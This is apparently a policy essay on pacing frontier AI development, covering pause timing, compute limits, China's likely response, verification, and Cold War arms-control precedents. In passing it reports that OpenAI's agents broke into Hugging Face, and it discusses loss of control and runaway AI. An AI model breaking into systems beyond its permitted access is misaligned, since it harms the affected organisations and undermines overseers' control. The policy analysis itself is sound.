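But researchers can still study existing models during a pause, as OpenAI showed when it used its own agents to test its defences. The value of the extra time depends on how soon they run out of things to learn from a model. Suppose, for illustration, that every three months they learn 63% of what remains to be learned from it. In a 12-month pause, they would learn 98% of what they could from one model. In four three-month pauses, each with a stronger model, they would learn 63% of what they could from each. That is more than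 two and a half times as much in total, and more of it would concern dangerous systems.

Researchers' need for frontier models is therefore a reason to prefer several shorter pauses to a single long, early pause. It is a weak reason to put off slowing down at all, because what researchers learn from one model can make the next step safer.

### What accumulates during a pause

Compute and ideas can accumulate while training is paused. A company that resumes might then jump to a much stronger model without building the intermediate ones in which it would have seen early signs of problems.

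Something like this may have happened recently at OpenAI. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of compute all at once. Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that came out around the time of the break in METR's data as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the earlier delay partly caused the sevenfold acceleration. Averaged over the two slow years and the roughly nine months since February, loss fell by about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate.

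Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give some idea of how large a leap could be. They trained small models with combinations of the methods and public data available in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. If a company's compute also quadrupled during a one-year halt, the annual rate in Gan's simulation, it could have seven or eight times as much effective compute for its next model. A ban on large training runs would not prevent all of this, because developers could keep collecting data and testing it on small models.

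Without the pause, however, the company would have reached at least the same level of compute and efficiency by the same date, and probably a higher one, because stronger AI would have helped with the research. Accumulation during a pause can shorten the resulting delay, but it is unlikely to make dangerous AI arrive sooner than it would have without the pause. The greater concern is the size of the first step after the pause. A government could reduce that danger by letting developers return to full speed gradually, with tests at each stage.

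Accumulation is also a problem for limits on a single measure of progress. Pachocki has proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with his company's loss curve and a list of drawbacks. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

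Dean and Larsen would limit compute instead. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and customers get 51%. The chips stay in use, but researchers can run fewer experiments to develop new methods. The permitted share would have to fall as total compute grows, because once compute has quadrupled, 20% of the new total is more than 66% of the old one.

### Whether companies would spend the time on products

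Altman said that OpenAI's first pause would affect later models but that the company still expected to release new ones soon, according to Liu. OpenAI was under strong commercial pressure. Its revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it had not caught up with Anthropic. Some online commenters suspected that "safety" might become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a pause was really for safety. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race may be impossible to reconcile with AI safety.

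Work on products does less harm than this suggests, because a chip answering customers' questions is not training a stronger model. But delay alone does little to make the next model safer, and in Gan's simulation a pause that moved all compute to customers barely reduced the risk. A slowdown therefore needs a minimum for safety research as well as a maximum for capability research, and somebody has to check both. Dean and Larsen would require companies to log all their computing work, including the model and data involved. They say determined cheaters could get around basic logs, but stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

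Companies could also do more safety research without slowing down. In a simulation from Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, early safety work that uses compute taken from customers cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying capabilities. Some of the benefit that advocates expect from a slowdown would therefore come from spending more on safety, which would reduce a company's revenue but not its research lead.

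### Early or late

A month's delay helps safety more at some stages of development than at others. Waiting is safer while systems are weak, but safety research done later is more relevant, and AI can do more of it.

Suppose the advances still to come carry a total risk of 50%, and each unit of safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk. Suppose also that a month of work produces one unit of research early on and three later.

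| One-month pause | State risk during that month | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| Early | 0.2% | 47.6% |
| Late | 3% | 44.6% |
| Late | 10% | 48.6% |
| Late | 15% | 51.4% |

The late pause does better than the early one if the state risk is below about 8% a month, and worse than no pause if that risk is above 12.5% a month. This comparison overstates the late pause's benefit, because the world will already have faced some of the 50% risk by the time it begins. So a pause of the same length can be very useful, nearly useless or harmful, depending on when it begins.

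A government that waited for the best moment would also have to recognise it. Progress sped up in February 2026 according to OpenAI's loss figures, but it may not have sped up yet by broader measures. IFP noted that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August, while Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a new, faster trend.

Even a clear trigger for shifting compute to safety can come too late. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models score 205 on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. But ptd acknowledges that the AI Futures Project's model puts AI that beats the top human experts at about 210. Five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of software task that AI could complete, and IFP says that such a doubling takes about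 seven months. At that rate, companies would start devoting a quarter of their compute to safety only about seven months before they had AI that beats the top human experts.

Since nobody can be sure of recognizing the right moment to slow down, it makes sense to increase safety research now, which reduces the American lead only a little, and to save most of the delay for stronger models. That plan works only if the government is ready to act when the delay is needed.

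### Preparing to slow down later

IFP's report, written in response to the employees' July letter, is mostly about that kind of readiness. It finds good evidence that companies are automating AI research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It does not recommend slowing down yet. Slower progress could slow economic growth and delay new cures, but unchecked automation might lead to AI-enabled attacks, a loss of control or a dangerous concentration of power in one company. IFP adds that if the government waits until something goes badly wrong, politicians may adopt crude measures such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would block useful AI along with dangerous research.

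It suggests a conditional alternative in which experts decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute into safety research, defences against misuse or wider use of existing AI. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today, as long as leaps like the one to Claude Mythos did not happen every day.

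Until then, IFP thinks the government should take only measures that meet five conditions:

- They target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They do as little as possible to slow the spread of existing AI.
- They are cheap or useful even if the danger turns out to be small.
- They do not systematically put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They do not create a regulator that is likely to misuse its power.

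The fourth condition counts against most unilateral slowdowns.

IFP lists 23 measures that it believes pass. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which would place staff inside the companies. Developers would also have to report serious incidents involving unreleased models. According to IFP, California's and New York's laws would not have required OpenAI to disclose its July break-in. The report calls for tighter chip controls to lengthen the American lead and leave more time to manage the risks. It also calls for research on how to verify an agreement. The US may already be able to enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action, but a reliable agreement with China would probably require better verification.

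These preparations would make a later slowdown quicker to start and harder to evade, and would use up almost none of the American lead. But they also take time, because Congress has to approve the money, CAISI has to hire people who could earn far more at the companies, and officials have to agree on thresholds with firms that will want them set high. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027. If that happens before the government is ready, officials will have to choose between doing nothing and the crude measures IFP hopes to avoid.

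## How China has responded and what it might do

Every estimate of how long the US could slow down depends on what China would do. American officials mostly assume that China would carry on. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks with China, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and replies that the US should find out whether China would pause. It points out that Bessent's argument depends on China refusing to cooperate, so Chinese cooperation might change the conclusion. President Trump's objection is harder to answer with diplomacy. He told reporters that the US was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way", which is a reason to refuse even a mutual slowdown.

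The US has never tried a national slowdown, so nobody has seen how China would react to one. The closest precedent is American limits on model releases. According to the Center for American Progress, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for some weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The government exempted Chinese open-weight models from its framework for such decisions. The Chinese company Moonshot still released Kimi K3 in July. However, these measures restricted sales but not research, and no American official presented them to Beijing as a reason to hold back.

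Chinese officials can make Bessent's argument in reverse. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write that Washington fears slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears slowing down would leave it further behind. Each government then cites the other's determination as its reason to continue, and neither finds out whether its fear was justified.

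### Beijing's reaction to the calls for a slowdown

Beijing responded to the September calls within two days, describing them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook" (Collins, 2026, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interests.

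This answer was hostile, but it is poor evidence that China would refuse to slow down. Amodei's essay had called for holding China back, and Guo complained about being treated as an enemy. He did not say that frontier AI was safe or that China would never accept limits on it.

Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a statement of China's conditions for the coming talks. The post attacked Anthropic and set out two principles, which the Center for American Progress quotes in translation. One is that the two sides should first distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The other is that if the US wants to talk about rules, it must first prove that they bind its own companies, for example through investigations and third-party audits. The post also mentioned joint testing and possible regulation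 of capabilities that could do serious harm.

The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because American states are already investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. A binding American slowdown would do much more to meet it. The first condition could be a bigger obstacle. The US government regards distillation as a security matter and China regards it as ordinary competition, but their positions are reversed on chip controls. Beijing could use the distinction between security and competition to limit the talks to a real danger, or to reject anything that would cost a Chinese company money.

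President Xi Jinping has repeatedly said that AI must stay "under human control", including at the launch of the Beijing-sponsored World AI Cooperation Organization. The phrase is vague and may not reflect concern about runaway AI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that "loss of control" has many definitions in China. An official who uses the term could mean an AI that escapes from a data centre or one that says things the party forbids, and only the first would be a reason to slow frontier research.

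### The talks of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) judged that the visit had given the two governments a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI. American analysts were more reserved. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), Xi seemed to want to extend the trade truce, gain time, and head off new tariffs and export controls. Those aims could make Beijing receptive to a slower race, but if it wants time to catch up, it has no need to slow down itself.

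In July Reuters reported that the US and Chinese governments were planning official talks on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. If Beijing sees a request for talks as a sign of weakness, it might see a US slowdown the same way.

China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first China-US dialogue on AI took place in Manhattan in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

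Xi then met Trump in Washington on 24 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes the meeting as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", apparently meaning free of new restrictions. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, which made him sound more willing than Trump, at least that day, to accept limits.

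Two days later both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House and the Chinese State Council used almost the same words, except that the American side preferred to call the technology "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments had not explained which incidents were serious enough to report or what a warning would contain (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

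In November, before a third meeting between the leaders, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The plan contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement,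 only Xi's call for more coordination on AI safety risks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military rule would work. At the summit, Trump also opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Nothing they have agreed to so far would slow either side's AI development. The alert channel could still reduce the risk of war, because a government that suffered an attack by a runaway AI might otherwise blame its rival. American officials could also use it to bring up a slowdown. But China's acceptance of the channel is little evidence that it would accept a limit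 on research, and the United States has not publicly proposed such a limit.

### What Chinese law controls

Chinese law regulates AI products more heavily than American federal law does. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. A technical standard from 2024 specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Most of these risks concern what a model says, including subversion, discrimination and the disclosure of personal information.

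These rules do little about the dangers a slowdown is meant to reduce. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company could use an unreleased model to automate its own research without filing anything under these rules. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, although it does not limit how fast they develop AI.

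The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warns about loss of control and about AI helping people make weapons, but the framework is advisory. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks but set no ceiling on capabilities.

China has a system for keeping AI products off the market but no known system for pacing research. It could probably extend the existing system to research faster than Washington could build one from scratch, since Chinese companies already answer to a regulator that can block their products. If Chinese regulators applied the filing rules to models that companies use only internally, that would be one of the clearest signs that Beijing was worried about takeoff.

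### How Chinese companies treat severe risks

Chinese companies have published much less about severe risks than the leading American ones. Besides Anthropic's count of 3 in 13 top Chinese companies with any published safety results, there is a comparison that applies the same measures to both countries. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for winter 2025 graded eight companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing:

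| Company | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C |
| xAI | US | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D |
| Meta | US | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

The big gap in the index's grades is between the top three American companies and everyone else. xAI and Meta did about as badly as the Chinese companies, so a slowdown that shifted the lead from Anthropic to xAI might reduce safety precautions as much as one that shifted it to DeepSeek. The index also depends heavily on what companies publish, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing about it gets a low grade. The organisation that produces the index campaigns for limits on AI.

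Some Chinese work on severe risks is public. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for dangers such as biological weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It reported that none of the models it tested had crossed its "red lines". So China has researchers who know how to test for loss of control, but the companies closest to the frontier do not have to act on their findings.

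A company's published safety policies are weak evidence of how it would behave in a takeoff. OpenAI received one of the highest grades, but its agents broke into Hugging Face seven months later.

### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

If China's government were determined to build superintelligence first, it would be unlikely to follow an American slowdown. It would lose less by following if it mainly wanted AI in factories, hospitals and offices, because it could keep deploying existing models.

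Official policy points mostly to the second aim. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for intelligent devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It sets no comparable deadline for human-level AI. Beijing also promotes open models abroad and had signed AI partnerships with 28 countries by July 2026, according to Asia Times.

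China's chip purchases also suggest that it isn't in a desperate race over the next two years, since a country in one would normally buy every chip it could get. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. Beijing seems willing to give up some speed now to depend less on the US later. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad and smuggled them in, so their orders understate what they use.

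However, the government's 2017 AI plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek has said since its founding that it is trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Official plans may also reveal little about any secret programme, or may change quickly once American companies show that AI can automate research.

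Most likely, the Chinese state is not yet racing to build superintelligence, but several Chinese companies are trying to build it. This difference matters less if the state does nothing to stop them. The companies compete fiercely within China, so each has a commercial reason to keep going even if Beijing does not want to beat the US to superintelligence.

### Follow, continue or accelerate

A simple example shows how much China's response matters. Suppose the US and China have been progressing at the same speed, with the US six months ahead, and the US then halves its speed.

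| Chinese response | Chinese speed, compared with before | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the US | 50% | Never |
| Same effort, with less to copy | 75% | 24 months |
| Same speed | 100% | 12 months |
| Accelerates | 125% | 8 months |

The best argument that China would follow a US slowdown is that doing so would serve the Communist Party's own interests. The Center for American Progress argues that the party's core aim is to stay in power and that a rogue AI causing chaos across the country would threaten this. Beijing would therefore have a reason to slow down even if it did not trust Washington or care about the rest of humanity. But the think tank adds that the party probably fears a reckless American company more than its own developers, whom it believes it can handle. If so, an American slowdown would remove the danger that worries Beijing most and leave it with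 less reason to restrain Chinese companies.

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners who are level should agree to cancel the race. On this view, an American slowdown that narrowed the gap would make a truce more attractive, at least to the US. Anthropic claims the opposite, that talks go best when the American lead is large.

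Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that if AI has "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last, the leading country has more reason to press on. They think that two countries that are level still gain little from racing. In a fast takeoff, however, they might not stay level for long, and a country that noticed it was slightly ahead would be tempted to abandon the truce.

If China were following a US slowdown, its regulators might tell companies to postpone large training runs, extend the filing rules to internal models, or let foreign experts see test results. Speeches about human control of AI would not be enough to show that China was following, since Xi has been making them while Chinese development continued.

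**Continuing as before** requires no decision by anyone and best fits the record of 2026. Moonshot released two major models, and the government discussed incidents but not speed and kept its plans for AI in the economy. Zhang and Du's account of Beijing's fears suggests that officials would hesitate to give up a chance to close the gap. If the US slowed down, Chinese companies would therefore most likely keep to their existing plans at first, while Beijing waited to see whether the Americans meant it.

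Slower Chinese progress would not prove that Beijing had chosen restraint, since a shortage of chips or of new American models to copy could also cause a slowdown. To tell, American officials would have to look at how many chips Chinese companies bought, how much of that compute they gave to research, and what regulators told them to do.

China might respond to a US slowdown by speeding up, either because it saw a chance to overtake or because it thought the slowdown was a trick. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. That prediction is about US pressure on China, rather than a slowdown by US companies. Amodei's plan would combine the two by slowing US companies and tightening chip controls, so if China then accelerated, nobody could be sure which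 measure had provoked it.

China's ability to accelerate is also limited. Because chips are in short supply, the quickest way would be to move compute from customers to research, or to pool several companies' chips in a national project. Beijing says it wants AI to spread through the economy, and either move would disrupt that. Signs of such a move would include sudden limits on Chinese AI services, a rush of orders for foreign chips, and leading researchers ceasing to publish. An end to open-weight releases would be an ambiguous sign, because companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models private.

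The US could test the premise by halving the speed of its frontier AI development for three months. On the assumptions in the table, this would use up only a month and a half of a six-month lead if China ignored it. The US would have to say in advance what it wanted China to do in return and how China could show it had done it, and should preferably not announce new chip controls in the same quarter. China accepted the incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal, but that was an easy request. China might need more than three months to decide on something as important as frontier research, so silence from Beijing would not prove that it was unwilling to reciprocate.

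### What verification would have to check

A Chinese promise to slow down too would be worth little unless the US could check it, and China would want the same assurance about American companies. Inspectors would need to know roughly how many advanced chips each country had, including smuggled ones and those its companies rented abroad. They would also need to know what the largest data centres were doing, how capable the strongest unreleased models were, and whether either side had stolen the other's models.

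Goldstein and Salib think that the most powerful systems will require large, conspicuous industrial sites, which makes cheating harder to hide. The sites' visibility would help inspectors find the chips, but it would help much less with enforcing a limit on research, because a data centre training a stronger model can look the same from outside as one running a model for customers. Inspectors would need access to records of the computing work, and probably people on site. The channel that the two governments agreed in September provides neither, since each government will decide for itself what to report.

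## What earlier technology races show

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each repeatedly held back in the arms race, usually without inspectors to confirm it. The other side's responses ranged from matching the restraint within days to secretly building the weapon its rival had given up. In other races, a country sped up to beat a rival that was much further behind than it feared.

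### Biological weapons: restraint that Moscow did not return

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons and backed a British proposal for an international ban. The US destroyed its stocks between 1970 and 1972 and let journalists watch. It gave up little, because it still had nuclear weapons. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that American planners also feared that poorer countries would adopt germ weapons as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb.

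At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger programme using the new techniques of genetic engineering. In April 1972 they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections, and they violated it for about 20 years. Their programme became by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The West learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Even then, Soviet leaders debated how to keep covering it up, as History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes.

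This case shows that a rival can sign a ban and secretly break it for decades. But there is little evidence that American restraint caused the Soviet expansion. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, places the Soviet decision somewhere between 1969 and 1971, so it may have come before Nixon's decision. A secret decree of August 1967 had already called for preparations to match a supposedly successful American programme.

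The Soviet biological weapons programme, begun in 1928, was so unproductive by the late 1960s that military commanders considered ending it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leadership, helped revive it. He wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West's, and knew that leaders would pay for weapons more readily than for medicine. He and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, argued that the US would use genetic engineering to make weapons. A real American programme would have made their argument easier.

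The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that the US had stopped developing germ weapons, but KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that it had not. The US helped to make this believable by using a Soviet general who secretly worked for it to pass Moscow false information that the work was continuing. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether American intelligence was "a little too clever", and the programme's historians call the deception "a horrendous mistake". An American AI slowdown could fail in a similar way if the government exempted secret military projects, or let China believe that it had.

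### Two halts to nuclear testing

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests during talks on a ban, and the Soviet Union accepted. Both countries hurried to finish tests before the halt. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union held 231 tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research group. From November 1958 they held none for almost three years.

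The talks stalled over inspections, and neither side fully committed to the halt. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower announced that the US was free to resume testing. On 8 August 1961, President Kennedy's national security adviser asked for a standby plan for resuming tests, according to the US State Department's *August 1961*, a list of documents from that month. Three weeks later Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and on 1 September it began a long series of tests that it had obviously prepared in advance. Premier Nikita Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany, according to a summary of his statement in Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*.

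After the Soviet Union broke the halt on nuclear testing in 1961, the US held a small underground test within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. Other countries could detect a large explosion almost immediately, but not the months of preparation for it, so the side that broke the halt gained a head start. The halt also postponed many tests rather than preventing them, since the two superpowers held about 175 in 1962 alone. If developers could spend an AI pause preparing a large training run, the pause would likewise give a head start to whoever broke it and postpone training runs rather than prevent them.

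The Soviet Union stopped testing alone on 6 August 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, its new leader, kept this up for 19 months, during which the US held more than 20 tests. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, identify several reasons for the American refusal:

- Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again".
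- The US was modernising its nuclear forces, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. Reagan said that the Soviets had finished their tests and now wanted to stop the US from catching up.
- Some officials thought that Moscow wanted to obstruct Reagan's planned missile defences, and a later Soviet document suggests that they were partly right.
- Gorbachev wrote to Reagan privately only a day before he announced the halt on television, which made it look like propaganda.

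Bidgood and Revill think the halt still revived discussion of test limits and helped prepare the way for a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older treaties in 1990. Gorbachev's willingness to continue the halt without an American response also reduced Western distrust. But a three-month or even six-month AI slowdown would leave much less time for such persistence.

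### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the US would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its strategic bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. Bush said he would do this whatever Moscow did, but he listed the steps he wanted in return. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts and a few other measures, including a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

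Neither side's pledges were legally binding, and *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* (Corin) describes them as impossible to verify. They still had large effects. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch) reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its fastest reduction ever.

Circumstances were unusually favourable. The Cold War was ending, the two countries had signed a major arms treaty in July, and both had largely finished their military build-ups. Both governments also needed to save money, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save 11 billion roubles. Even so, Gorbachev's advisers had to persuade senior officials in Moscow that the American offer was genuine.

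Bush acted mainly because of a failed coup in August 1991, during which Soviet civilian leaders lost control of their nuclear arsenal. He wanted Moscow to collect and destroy weapons that might otherwise fall into the wrong hands. The danger came more from a government losing control of its own weapons than from a deliberate attack, which makes this case the closest parallel to the main argument for slowing AI. But both sides withdrew weapons that many of their own officers no longer wanted, and neither gave up its long-range missiles.

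The quick exchange also followed years of unanswered offers. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

### Racing against an imagined rival

Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American effort to build one first. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe knew how able their former colleagues were. But in early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Germany kept a small research programme but never built a working reactor.

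The Allies did not find convincing evidence that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb until November 1944, when an American intelligence team searched German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The Manhattan Project, which by then employed more than 100,000 people, continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the reason for the project had disappeared, but almost nobody followed him. The US first tested a bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

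Racing to build the atomic bomb was a reasonable choice given what the Allies knew in 1942, because a Nazi monopoly on it would have been a catastrophe. The mistake is easier to see in 1944, when evidence about Germany no longer affected the project. The race also helped the Soviet Union, whose spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb. In August 1949 it tested a close copy, which it could not have made without the American project.

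Belief in a missile gap was another mistake about a rival's progress. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many American officials expected the Soviets to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union had about four, far fewer than the US. The US still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

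Khrushchev had encouraged the error by boasting. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government feared that test-ban inspectors might discover how much it had exaggerated its arsenal. A government may therefore refuse inspections because it is weaker than it pretends, and its rival may take the refusal as evidence of secret strength. AI companies have similar reasons to exaggerate, since they want investors and customers to think they are at the frontier.

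### The hydrogen bomb: restraint that nobody tried

After the Soviet test of August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bomb. The government's main scientific advisers on nuclear weapons, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed the programme that October. Six of them thought the US should never build a hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the US invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. They thought the pledge would not require inspectors, because existing methods could detect a test. They also thought American atomic bombs could deter countries from breaking it.

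Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead with developing a hydrogen bomb. The US tested one in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Soviet scientists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since the 1940s, and Andrei Sakharov proposed the design tested in 1953 in 1948, so American restraint in 1950 could not have kept a Soviet project from starting. But the Soviet government ordered a larger effort in February 1950, less than a month after Truman's announcement. It is unclear whether it would have done so without the announcement. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and would not have reciprocated.

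Even if Sakharov was right, trying restraint might have been fairly safe. In 1950 the US had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about five. In 1952 the US tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which was more powerful than the Soviet weapon of 1953. Herbert York, who had run an American weapons laboratory, later argued that the US could have waited for evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb test and still built its own in time. The advisers' proposal depended on having a good fallback if the Soviet Union refused. In AI, the nearest equivalent is the American lead in chips, but it would protect the US less if takeoff gave a rival a large advantage within months.

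### What made restraint easier to return

The four cases in which a country actually held back differ in several ways:

| Case | Could the rival see the restraint? | How important was the weapon? | Which side was ahead? | Danger to the owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test halt, 1958–61 | Explosions yes, preparations no | Very important | US | Fallout | Both kept it for almost three years, then Moscow broke it |
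| US ends germ weapons, 1969 | Closures yes, absence of secret work no | Minor to the US, potentially major to some Soviet planners | US in biology | Accidents and epidemics | Secret Soviet expansion |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Mostly | Very important | Roughly level, with the US modernising faster | Limited | US kept testing |
| Withdrawals, 1991 | Only partly | Declining | Roughly level in nuclear weapons | Loss of control during a political crisis | Soviet cuts within eight days |

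Being able to see what a rival was doing mattered less than one might expect. The US could detect most Soviet nuclear tests, so it knew when Gorbachev stopped testing, but it kept testing anyway. In 1991 each side cut its nuclear forces without being able to check most of what the other did. A government that wants to hold back may accept poor evidence that its rival is doing the same, while one that wants to continue can dismiss even good evidence as a trick. Secrecy mattered most for biological weapons, because a programme could be hidden in a few buildings. AI data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, but code and model weights are much easier to copy and hide than missiles.

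Governments gave up weapons most readily when they no longer considered them decisive. This is discouraging for AI, because people who expect a takeoff think that whoever leads it could dominate everyone else. But Beijing's plans suggest that it still sees AI mainly as a tool for its economy. If so, it might give up some frontier research more easily than an American strategist would expect.

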